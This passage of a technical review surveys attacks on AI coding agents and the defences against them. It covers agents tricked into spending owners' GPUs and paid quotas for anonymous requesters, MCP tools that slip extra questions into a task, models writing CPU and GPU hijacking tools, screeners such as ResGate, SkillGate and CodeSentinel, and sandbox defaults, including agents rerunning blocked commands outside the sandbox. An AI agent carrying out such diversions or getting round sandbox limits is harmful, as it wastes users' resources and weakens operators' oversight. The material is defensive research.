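Attacks succeeded least often against Gemini, but in most of the failed attacks, the agent never used the resource. Only 4.8% of the failures ended in a refusal or another safety-based response, compared with about half for the other models. Gemini therefore stopped about 1.4% of all attacks against it on safety grounds, while the others stopped between 5% and 9%. The low success rate of attacks on Gemini apparently wasn't due to greater caution.

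Zeng and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Codex, where 72.3% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 57.1% for attacks aimed at computing capacity and 79.6% for those aimed at quotas. The researchers had turned off Codex's approval prompts and given it full access to the machine, so these figures don't measure the protection its usual restrictions would provide.

Two live demonstrations used real resources. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent responded to an outside request by using its owner's paid account to evaluate a model. In a group chat on the workplace app Lark, another agent used a GPU to fine-tune a model for the attacker. The researchers had deployed both agents themselves, so these cases show that the method works outside the simulation but not that criminals are using it.

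### ResGate and the limits of checking the request

Zeng and colleagues also built a defence, ResGate, which checks a request before the agent starts work. A small language model identifies whether the request involves a valuable resource, the resource's category, and the intended action, such as checking its status, consuming it or transferring it. Fixed code then compares the category and action with a list of what that requester may do. ResGate takes the requester's identity from the login session, so writing "I am authorised" in the request has no effect. If the model cannot produce usable output, ResGate blocks the request.

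ResGate reduced the average attack success rate on OpenClaw from 84.1% to 23.6%. The rate fell from 76.9% to 12.7% for attacks on computing capacity and from 93.9% to 19.3% for attacks on quotas. None of the three existing defences in the comparison brought the average below 55.1%. The two that reduced it substantially also cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks to about 65%, while ResGate lowered it only from 90.4% to 89.3%.

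The test suited an identity check well because every attacker was anonymous and was allowed only to check a resource's status, while every legitimate task came from an owner who was allowed to do anything. The attacks that still got through must therefore have been ones that the model mistook for status checks or for requests involving no valuable resource. A company would have harder cases, such as an employee who may use the GPUs for one project but not another. ResGate's model reports the purpose of a request, but the fixed rules ignore it, so an authorised user can use the resource for anything.

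Completion of legitimate tasks fell by 1.1 percentage points overall, but the change was larger for some types of task. Completion fell from 95.3% to 78.0% for communication tasks and rose from 85.3% to 97.3% for computing tasks. ResGate can only allow or block a request, so it cannot have helped the agent to complete more tasks. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, so the overall drop is an unreliable measure of how much ResGate interferes with legitimate tasks.

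ResGate would probably not stop the computation in the running example. Its model receives only the user's request to test a script, and it makes one decision before the agent opens the script or the helper file. The request would come from someone entitled to run code, whether a stranger wrote the helper file or a customer of a hosted service wrote it to get free computing. ResGate could help if the script came from someone with no right to use the machine, provided the model identified testing a script as a use of computing power. Even a version that read the attached files could miss a compiled payload or one downloaded later, so the machine would still need limits on the running process.

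### Extra work hidden in a tool's results

An attacker can also divert an agent after it has accepted a legitimate request. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with MCP tools that performed their advertised function but sometimes gave the agent an extra question to answer. The agent treated the question as part of the user's task. The tool then sent the answer to the attacker and gave the agent the result it had originally requested. The attacker thus used a model the user was paying for, without running a separate program such as a miner.

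Unit 42 identifies a related risk in MCP sampling, a feature that lets a tool server request text from the user's model. A malicious server could exploit this to use up the user's quota on tasks the user didn't request.

Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 77.25% for one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in three agent frameworks, although the abstract presents this figure alongside four families of models. The figure appears to measure correct answers, because the researchers compare it with the model's published score of 87.1% on the same questions. In the one framework where they compared all four models, the rates ranged from 43.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 75.6% for GPT-4o.

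The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could obtain long or complex work this way. In that framework, an extra question used about 5,100 to 9,100 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) on average, largely because the model had to process the user's task again along with it. Asking the same question directly would have cost the attacker much less, so the attack, like mining, makes sense only because the victim pays.

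The user would have had difficulty noticing the extra work, because it added an average of 18.62% to the cost of a task and about three seconds to its duration, less than the normal variation between an agent's runs. For tools that control a web browser, the attacker could have inserted up to eight questions while keeping the cost within the normal range. Two security scanners also failed to find the attack. One gave the altered tools the same results as the originals, and the other raised a single warning, about mathematical symbols in a calculator's description.

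Reading the logs afterwards worked better, but only under favourable conditions. When the researchers asked a language model to look for a back door operating through tool calls, it caught 61% of the attacks and correctly cleared 95% of the normal logs. It did much better on a simple agent framework than on OWL, a more complex one, where it caught only about 39% of the attacks. When they asked more generally whether the agent had strayed from its task, the model caught almost every attack but correctly cleared only 19% of the normal logs. Agents take so many detours in normal use that this broader check raises too many false alarms to be useful.

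### Running up the bill

A malicious tool can also waste a model's computation without using its answers. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes tool servers that draw an agent into long exchanges while still letting it give the user a correct answer. The largest increase it reports in the cost of a query, 658 times, comes from a simulated agent with prepared tool responses.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, argue that such an attack can succeed even when the agent completes the task, because the unnecessary resource use is itself the harm. They propose that software outside the agent's control give each part of a task a fixed token budget, which the agent cannot renew by retrying. Such a budget works better against exhaustion than against diversion. It would stop a query from using hundreds of times the usual number of tokens, but to catch the 19% increase in LeechHijack,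 it would have to be so tight that it would interrupt many ordinary tasks.

### Filling the machine

Other experiments have tried to exhaust the resources of the computer on which an agent runs code. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, July 2025) examined what happens when a user asks a hosted code interpreter to do very heavy work. The CIRCLE benchmark has 1,260 prompts aimed at the processor, memory or disk. Sixty make a plain technical request, and the other 1,200 add a harmless-sounding reason, such as calibrating a test system. Chua ran them on seven models from OpenAI and Google, and another model classified the results.

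| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases, the model wrote inadequate code, asked a question or offered a safer alternative. The low refusal rates show that these models, which are now old, would seldom have protected the provider by refusing. The rates aren't evidence that anyone could have brought down the service, because Chua kept the prompts within the interpreters' usual limits, such as one or two gigabytes of memory, to avoid doing damage. A completed task was therefore often one the interpreter could handle safely. One of the plain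 requests was to encode and decode data repeatedly for up to two and a half minutes, which a software tester could reasonably want.

A timeout may even mean that the provider's protection worked. Google stopped code after 30 seconds, which helps explain why its models have so many timeouts. The paper gives Chua's own time limit as five minutes in one place and three in another. If completed tasks and timeouts both count as attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini attempted the work at similar rates, 85% and 82%.

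Chua concludes that a harmless-sounding reason weakens the models' defences. The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash don't support this, because it refused none of the requests made without such a reason. It mostly failed those requests by writing inadequate code.

The evidence of actual outages is stronger for agents that companies host themselves. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents that run as web services. Their program, AgentDoS, searched each agent's code for operations that use memory or disk space, then wrote and refined ordinary-looking requests until the agent stopped responding. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents, and 15 of the flaws have received official vulnerability numbers.

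Many of the agents had only partial limits on resource use. One limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes, and each conversation to a fixed number of messages. But it never deleted the downloaded files, so an attacker could start new conversations and repeat the download until the disk was full. Luo and colleagues gave each agent only the minimum hardware its developers recommended, or ten gigabytes of disk space if they made no recommendation. It would take 34 downloads of 300 megabytes to fill a ten-gigabyte disk, but more than 3,000 to fill a one-terabyte disk. Exploiting these flaws could therefore take much longer on a larger server than it did in the tests.

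### Tools that occupy the processor or GPU

The requests in CIRCLE and AgentDoS come from the agent's user, whereas in *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) the attacker publishes a malicious tool and waits for a user to install it. The researchers had language models write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including processor and GPU hijacking. They produced 1,300 purely harmful tools and hid the same kinds of code in 5,727 real tools.

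A tool counted as hijacking the processor or GPU if it pushed usage above a set threshold. A cryptocurrency miner would meet this test, but so would a program that performed useless calculations. The experiment therefore shows that tools can exhaust computing resources, but not necessarily that they can divert them.

Safety training did not stop GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Pro from writing working tools for every behaviour, at a cost of two to three cents each. The reported success rate was 100% largely because the researchers rejected failed attempts and kept asking until a tool passed an automatic test. When they accepted the first attempt from three smaller models with weakened safety training, only 2% to 38% of the processor hijackers worked, compared with 64% to 87% of the GPU hijackers.

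Hu and colleagues then ran six scanners on the tools and counted a tool as detected if any scanner gave a warning. Together, the scanners missed 85% of the GPU hijackers that had no other function, but only 8% of the processor hijackers. The three scanners designed for agent tools each missed at least 93% of both kinds. Bandit, a general checker for Python code, made almost all the detections of processor hijacking.

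The scanners appeared to do better when the harmful code was inside a real tool, missing 21.5% of the GPU hijackers and 5.2% of the processor hijackers. But they also flagged about two-thirds of the 1,147 harmless repositories in the study. Because they flagged tools with a hidden GPU hijacker only slightly more often (78.5%), a warning is weak evidence that a tool contains one. One likely reason is that legitimate machine-learning tools also contain code that keeps a GPU busy for a long time.

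## Screening code and instructions before anything runs

As the MalTool scanners' false alarms showed, judging a screening method requires both its detection rate (the share of malicious files it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless files it flags). Neither is enough alone, because a method can achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every file, or a perfect false-alarm rate by flagging none.

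Some screening methods search code for known patterns, some use a separate model to check code or instructions, and some rely on the agent to detect danger while it works.

### Patterns in code

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The simplest kind searches for suspicious text, such as the path to a password file, while more complex kinds trace how data moves through the program. The pre-installation check for pip commands also uses fixed rules.

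In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) combined five methods. They searched for dangerous commands, measured statistical oddities that suggest encoded text, traced data from sensitive files to the network, looked for unusual combinations of code libraries, and compared each skill's description with its code. They tested the combined methods on 2,000 real skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting payloads into real skills.

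It caught 62% of the malicious skills overall. It caught 93% of those that stole data, 28% of those that used a remote script, and none of the 11 that deleted or damaged the user's files. Legitimate clean-up scripts use the same deletion commands, so a rule against them would flag many harmless programs.

Chen and colleagues then scanned the main instruction files of 138,133 public skills and flagged 1.75% of them. They inspected the highest-scoring skills by hand and found that most were legitimate security tools, which need dangerous-looking code to work. The scan left out the scripts that accompany skills, where malicious code is more likely to be, so it does not show how common malicious skills are.

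### A separate model as judge

Static rules also often miss prompt injections. *SkillVetBench* (2026) describes a test of 100 skills, 19 of which contained them. The malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged none of the 19, the scanner ClawScan flagged three, and a language model flagged all of them.

But adding a model doesn't always help. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Without a model, the scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills and flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With a small language model, it caught 68 and flagged 40. The two versions also used different rules for what counted as an alarm, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

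*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods so that the model reads only what the rules flag. It intercepts a skill on its way to the agent and searches it for 530 patterns. If nothing matches, it lets the skill through. Otherwise, it sends up to 20 short passages around the matches to a language model, which labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score. By default, SkillGate blocks a skill if the model labels it malicious with at least 70% confidence. Of the rest, it holds the more strongly suspected skills for a person to review and only warns about the others.

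SkillGate's evaluation used 1,500 real skills and 150 malicious ones written for the test. The patterns alone matched 90% of the malicious skills but also 27.1% of the harmless ones. With the model's check added, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and falsely flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. The model removed about 389 false alarms but also cleared about 20 malicious skills that the patterns had caught. The 1.13% is approximate because false alarms ranged from 7 to 24 over three runs.

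Screening took 0.8 seconds per skill on average, and the model read 77% fewer tokens than if it had read every file in full, with little loss of accuracy. When it did read every file in full, it caught 80.4% of the malicious skills and falsely flagged 1.76%. Inside Cisco's scanner, the same model caught only 18%. Yang and colleagues attribute this low rate to the scanner's cautious severity rules.

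The SkillGate evaluation did not include attackers who knew about the system, and its threat model excludes them. This is a serious gap, because the patterns are public and the model never examines a skill that matches none of them. The version that screens installations also reads only a package's Markdown files, which contain its instructions, so it would miss a payload in a separate script, such as the helper file in the running example.

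### Removing hidden instructions from code

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to check the code that a coding assistant is about to read, whereas ResGate uses one to check a user's request. CodeSentinel is designed to remove hidden instructions rather than reject the whole file.

CodeSentinel first divides the code into parts and picks out comments, quoted text, names, and conspicuous code with little connection to the rest of the program. It then checks these parts in three stages:

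1. Fixed rules look for invisible characters and phrases that try to override the model's instructions.
2. A small local model measures how improbable the text is, because text that an attacker has optimised by computer often looks strange.
3. CodeSentinel replaces a part with a neutral version and measures how much the local model's prediction changes. If renaming one variable changes the verdict on a piece of code from "safe" to "vulnerable", the original name was probably steering the model.

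By default, CodeSentinel removes or neutralises what it flags only in the copy that the assistant's model reads, not in the original file. It could therefore stop a comment from misleading the model, but a code payload, such as the helper file's computation, would still run.

Across six kinds of attack, CodeSentinel's average F1 score was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the best existing defence. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, but doesn't give the false-alarm rate. A perfect score is 1. With CodeSentinel, attack success fell from 27.1% to 7.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 18.3% to 5.8% on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Cleaning harmless code also reduced the share of correct solutions to one set of small programming tasks by 6.2 percentage points.

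Cheng and colleagues did test attackers who knew how the defence worked. CodeSentinel's score fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when attackers added 20 unusual but harmless pieces of text as distractions. It fell to 0.66 when they adjusted the surrounding code to make the hidden trigger look ordinary, and to 0.62 when they repeated the trigger so that removing any one copy made little difference. (The paper's text calls this score F1, but its table calls it AUROC, a different measure.)

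### The agent's own judgement

An operator can also have the agent check a skill package for danger before installing it, using a set of instructions such as Skill Vetter. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Skill Vetter with two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. On two collections of harmful and harmless skills, the agents caught 97% to 99% of the harmful ones. On four sets of skills that attackers' tools had rewritten to hide the same kinds of harmful behaviour, they caught between 0% and 22%.

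The agents could also miss a problem that nobody had specially disguised. According to its documentation, one skill deleted temporary files only after the user confirmed. Its script deleted them without confirmation, but OpenClaw accepted the documentation as accurate.

*SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the agent's judgement throughout a task. A language model writes a set of security rules, up to 10,000 characters long, based on either known attacks or an agent's recorded failures, and the operator adds them to the agent's standing instructions. The rules list warning signs and tell the agent to refuse harmful requests completely, but no software outside the model enforces the refusal.

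The researchers tested six models on RedCode, the benchmark of risky code that CIBER also used. General rules based on known attacks reduced the average success rate of harmful execution requests from 67.4% to 43.6%, about the same as the 42.7% with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests. Rules written for the exact type of attack reduced the rate to 14.5%, but an operator would have to know in advance which type to expect.

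Some of the improvement may come from rules disrupting the model's work rather than helping it recognise danger. With general rules based on recorded failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, but only 7.4% of the attacks succeeded because most of its attempts failed.

SkillShield's false alarms were rare. With rules based on known attacks, the models refused at most 0.14% of 731 legitimate programming tasks on average. But the models only responded to the task descriptions without doing the tasks, so the test did not measure whether the rules made them worse at programming. The rules add about 2,400 tokens to each model call.

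Wu and colleagues tried two standard ways of rewording harmful requests but did not adapt either to SkillShield's rules. They also did not separately test instructions hidden in files, so their results provide little evidence about indirect prompt injection.

### Different tests, different rates

Detection and false-alarm rates depend heavily on the test files. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, trained simple text classifiers on several collections of skills. When the test skills came from the same collections, the best classifier flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. On unfamiliar collections it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but its false-alarm rate rose to 62.4%, apparently because it had learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of danger.

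Results for Cisco's scanner without a language model vary even more:

| Test | What counted as an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | 91% | 55% |
| Li and colleagues, SkillTrustBench | Default verdict | 79% | 30% |
| Yang and colleagues | Medium severity or above | 47% | 17% |
| Li and colleagues, MalSkillBench | Default verdict | 45% | 13% |
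| Wang and colleagues | High severity or above | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The settings explain part of this range, and Wang and colleagues also gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text. But Li and colleagues used the same settings on both of their collections, and the detection rates still differed by 34 percentage points. The rate on one collection is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

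### When malicious files are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if nearly every file is harmless. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious and a screener has SkillGate's measured rates. Among 100,000 files, 100 are malicious, and the screener catches about 77 of them. It also flags 1.13% of the 99,900 harmless files, or about 1,129. The share of alarms that are real is

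77 / (77 + 1,129) = 6.4%.

About one alarm in 16 is real. With SkillGate's patterns alone, the screener would catch 90 malicious files but raise about 27,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 300 would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real at SkillGate's detection rate.

In SkillGate's own test, 87.5% of the alarms were correct, largely because 9.1% of the skills were malicious. The share of malicious skills varies between registries and is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues recovered 157 malicious skills from one source in their benchmark, which has 98,380 records, or about one in 600. By contrast, Yang and colleagues cite a report that roughly 20% of the skills listed on ClawHub were malicious in February 2026. At that level, 94% of SkillGate's alarms would be correct.

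Whether 6.4% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A security team might be willing to review 1,206 files instead of 100,000, but a developer whose harmless installations keep failing may turn the screener off.

### What no checker can decide

Better rules and models can improve these rates, but no general procedure can correctly decide what every program will do. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would delete the user's files. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the checker predicts it won't, and otherwise stops without deleting them. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

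The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle every possible program and always give the right answer. A checker can avoid the problem by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe, but it will then reject some harmless programs. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate for the software that people install.

A more ordinary obstacle is that some code is fetched only after screening. In the 0DIN demonstration, the payload was in a DNS record outside the repository, so even an ideal checker could have flagged only the script that would run it.

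Some screeners also use evidence from a trial run in an isolated environment. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave their model a record of such a run along with each skill's contents, false alarms fell from 21 to 5 among the 60 harmless skills, and missed detections fell from 26 to 17 among the 80 malicious ones.

Li and colleagues' SkillSentry plants decoy files and passwords, then compares what happens with and without the skill. It caught about 95% of the harmful skills in the two mixed collections and falsely flagged 2% to 4% of the harmless ones. But on a sample from one collection it took two minutes and about 188,000 input tokens per skill. A trial run also shows only what the program did that time, which may differ from what it does later.

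### NIST's argument about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

Vassilev assumes that a policy divides prompts into allowed and blocked ones, and treats guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof. In the first version of the argument, Vassilev also assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. The number of blocked prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always lengthen one with harmless text.

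The proof uses the statement that every program that outputs a particular blocked prompt is longer than some large number, *n*. This must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because only finitely many programs have length *n* or less. If the checker could prove it for one of them, a short program could search through the possible proofs, find such a prompt and output it, which would make the statement false. The checker therefore cannot prove the statement for any of these prompts. A second version of the argument covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

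Vassilev's theorem doesn't establish NIST's conclusion about guardrails. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need that information to recognise the prompt as harmful. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but it would be finite and would stop every adversarial prompt. The theorem doesn't rule out such a guardrail.

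The experiments better support the practical advice, since disguised skills defeated Skill Vetter and informed attackers weakened CodeSentinel. Vassilev recommends searching for new attacks, updating guardrails continually and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have, and the proof contains no method for finding one.

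### Leaving less for later defences

Imperfect screening can still be useful if it reduces what later defences must handle. In the base-rate example, 23 of the 98,794 files that pass are malicious, or about one in 4,300, down from one in 1,000 before screening. Chen and colleagues propose static analysis for every skill, a language model for the roughly 2% that static analysis cannot confidently classify, and a sandbox to contain what runs.

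Layers work best when they miss different attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a danger in 84% of runs with a malicious compiled program, while static analysis caught 42% of such skills. For payloads hidden in other data, static analysis caught 93% of skills, while Claude mentioned a danger in 56% of runs. The two sets of samples only partly overlapped, and a mention counted even if Claude then carried out part of the attack. SkillGate's layers complement each other less well because its model cannot catch anything that the patterns miss.

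The figure of one in 4,300 also holds only if attackers don't adapt. An attacker who tests a file against the screener before releasing it, as TrojanForge did with agents, is more likely to get through. Even without such testing, the best outside static scanner in *AgentTrap* (2026) flagged only 50 of 91 malicious tasks. Screening may therefore leave fewer attacks for later defences to stop, but those may be the best disguised.

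## Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what a malicious file can reach when it runs, even if screening missed it. It can therefore reduce the damage from payloads that no screener could have read in advance, such as the one in the 0DIN demonstration.

### Levels of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages files, memory, devices and network connections for every program on the machine. A program can do arithmetic without help, but it has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file or contact another computer. A program that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine, so sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the real kernel a hostile program can reach.

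The lightest sandboxes run a program on the ordinary system and have the kernel block some of its requests. macOS does this with the Seatbelt framework. On Linux, Landlock restricts files, seccomp restricts system calls, and bubblewrap gives a program a reduced view of the files and network. Child processes inherit the restrictions, so in the running example they would also apply to the background computation. To escape, a hostile program needs a gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel. Commands run at close to normal speed, but some stop working. Anthropic says these include Docker (a program for running containers) and most database clients in Claude Code's sandbox.

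A container has its own file system, process list and network settings, but it shares the host's kernel. To escape, a hostile program has to find a flaw in that kernel or in the software that runs the container. Containers start quickly. Pillar Security gives a start time of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona, a container-based product. The main inconvenience is that someone has to prepare a container with all the tools the project needs.

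gVisor, an open-source program from Google, adds a substitute kernel between the container and the host. As Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* explains, gVisor intercepts all the container's system calls and handles them itself. A hostile program has to defeat the substitute and then attack the real kernel through the limited set of system calls that the substitute may make. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls, and gVisor omits some Linux features, so some software won't run in it.

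A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. A program that takes over this kernel must still break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, notes that Amazon Web Services uses microVMs to run its customers' code. The paper treats containers as weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank Seatbelt against either, because which is stronger depends on the attack. Each microVM needs its own share of memory and a processor that supports virtualisation. Pillar Security reports that the product E2B starts one in about 150 milliseconds, so the delay is small.

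WebAssembly is an instruction format for running programs inside a browser or another host program, called a runtime. The program gets one block of memory and can reach files or the network only through functions that the runtime supplies, so a hostile program has to defeat the runtime to reach anything else. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, the full version of Trend Micro's study, compares two OpenAI products. ChatGPT's Canvas used WebAssembly to run Python as a single process in the user's browser, with temporary files held in memory. The Data Analyst tool used a container on OpenAI's servers, with many processes and a full file system. WebAssembly is easy to start, but many ordinary tools are not available in its format.

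*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox. One uses WebAssembly, another Apple's container software and the third a virtual machine. All three communicate with the agent in the same way, so users can now change the level of isolation without changing the agent.

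### What a hostile program can reach

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products with default settings on one Linux server. They ran the same data-analysis script 100 times in each and counted the distinct system calls that the sandbox software made to the host's kernel. They also checked 14 system features that past attacks have used, and ran 28 tests for leaks of information about the host.

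| Product | Type of isolation | Different system calls to the host | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Leaks about the host (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that every architectural measure clearly separates the types of isolation. Their results for system calls and leaks support this, but those for risky features don't, since two of the three microVM products did no better than the container. One reason is that Arrakis gave programs inside the sandbox access to a device for creating further virtual machines. The counts of risky features are also hard to compare, because a risky feature in a microVM may belong to the microVM's own kernel, and exploiting it wouldn't necessarily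 endanger the host.

Daytona's results are a poor guide to containers in general because it runs its containers in a privileged mode, which turns off the filter Docker normally applies to system calls. A leak is much less serious than an escape, though knowing the host's exact kernel version could help an attacker choose an exploit. The researchers didn't attempt any escapes, so their figures show how much a hostile program could try to attack, not how often it would succeed.

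### Files, network and credentials

File access, network access and credentials need separate limits, because even a strong barrier around the kernel doesn't restrict how a program uses the access it has been given.

Anthropic restricts file and network access together because, it says, neither restriction is enough on its own. If a sandbox prevents a program from changing anything outside the project but leaves the network open, the program can still read an access key and send it away. If the sandbox blocks the network but lets the program write anywhere, the program can alter a file that another program will later run with normal network access.

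Even a restrictive sandbox leaves the agent with any credentials the user has given it. If the agent needs a GitHub token and a connection to GitHub, a hostile program can use the token there, perhaps to delete a repository, without sending it to an attacker. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that this is also true inside a microVM, where an agent with excessive permissions still has every credential it was given.

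Egress control limits which outside addresses a program may contact. It usually works through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted connections. Claude Code's proxy checks the site name in each connection request. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let a program send stolen data to an attacker's account there. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections, so a program may be able to disguise its real destination. A company can prevent this with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy then has access to everything the agent sends.

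Claude Code can optionally mask credentials. A command receives only a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key into requests to approved sites. This protects the key from theft but not from misuse at those sites. The agents in ResourceHijackBench similarly refused to hand over keys but used them on an attacker's behalf. A key with narrower rights, such as permission to read one repository, would reduce the damage from misuse.

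The cloud version of Codex removes secrets before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This protects them from the agent's later mistakes. But the secrets are available during an earlier setup phase, which can also use the network to install packages. A malicious package installed in that phase could run while both the secrets and the network were available.

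### Defaults in four coding agents

The table gives the defaults for commands that agents run on the user's own computer, as the four companies documented them in 2026.

| Agent | Sandbox | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network access from the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Project folder and a temporary folder | No sites allowed in advance |
| Codex | On | Project folder and temporary folders | Off |
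| Cursor | On in the recommended mode, for commands that can work inside it | Project folder and temporary folders | A built-in list of package registries and development sites |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Project folder, under the default macOS profile | Depends on the method and profile |

Gemini CLI offers several kinds of sandbox. Google describes gVisor as the strongest, but Gemini CLI never selects it automatically, so a user has to install it and select it explicitly.

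A sandbox can restrict writing much more tightly than reading. With Claude Code's sandbox on, commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, and there is no built-in list of credential files to block. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar default, in which the agent can read files outside the project without approval. Cursor added a stricter option on 1 October 2026. In both products, keeping secrets on the machine therefore depends mainly on the network rules.

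Cursor's default network list allows access to github.com, several storage services, and the Python and JavaScript package registries. Routine installations need the registries, but a malicious package could arrive from them as easily as a legitimate one.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. MCP servers on the user's machine and hooks run outside it with the user's full access. The sandbox would not contain an MCP server named in a project's settings, or a hook like those in the suspected North Korean attacks. To contain these, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

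Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can make it refuse to start instead. Claude Code also has no sandbox on native Windows, whereas Codex does (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code and Cursor may let the agent rerun it outside the sandbox with approval from the user or a classifier, depending on the settings.

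Several of these rules would have applied to the 0DIN attack. Claude Code's sandbox prevents commands from accessing the network directly, so the script's DNS lookup would probably have failed, and the attacker's remote connection would have needed approval. But the agent might then have proposed running the setup command outside the sandbox, and a user or classifier might have approved it because it looked like an ordinary part of installing the software.

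These defaults are partly a compromise between security and convenience. When Cursor's developers tested agents in a sandbox, the agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for the permissions they needed. The developers had to change the harness to explain the restrictions to the model. But a sandbox can also save the user time, because the harness can run sandboxed commands without asking for approval each time.

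### Kudelski Security's comparison

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, Kudelski Security, November 2026) compares four sandboxes that users can add to a coding agent: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. These work at different levels, so they don't all protect against the same failure.

nono uses Landlock to restrict a process for as long as it runs. It can also give each tool call its own limited permissions, which addresses the problem of an agent holding broad credentials for a whole session. But the process still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat it.

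Docker Sandboxes give each agent a microVM with its own kernel. Docker's *Default security posture* states that the product blocks outgoing traffic, including direct DNS requests, unless a rule allows it. However, the agent works on the user's real project folder and its changes appear on the host immediately, so the microVM does not stop a hostile program from damaging the project.

Microsandbox, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, also uses microVMs. They found that its host-side software ran without a system-call filter and that all seven extra protections they checked were left for the operator to add. The software that runs its microVMs had no published vulnerabilities, but they didn't count this in its favour, because they found no sustained effort to look for any.

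NVIDIA's OpenShell uses a policy to restrict an agent's file access, processes and network connections. The default policy, described in NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, gives the agent a separate user account and lets it write mainly to its own working and temporary folders. The network rules list both the permitted addresses and the programs that may contact them. The default rules work with Claude Code, but Codex needs a custom policy before it can reach its own model. The file restrictions use whatever version of Landlock the host's Linux kernel supports, so an older kernel may enforce fewer of them.

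*Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) recommends combining OpenShell's policy with the separate kernel of Red Hat's sandboxed containers, because neither protects against every kind of attack. The combination takes more work to set up, and the user has to maintain two sets of rules.

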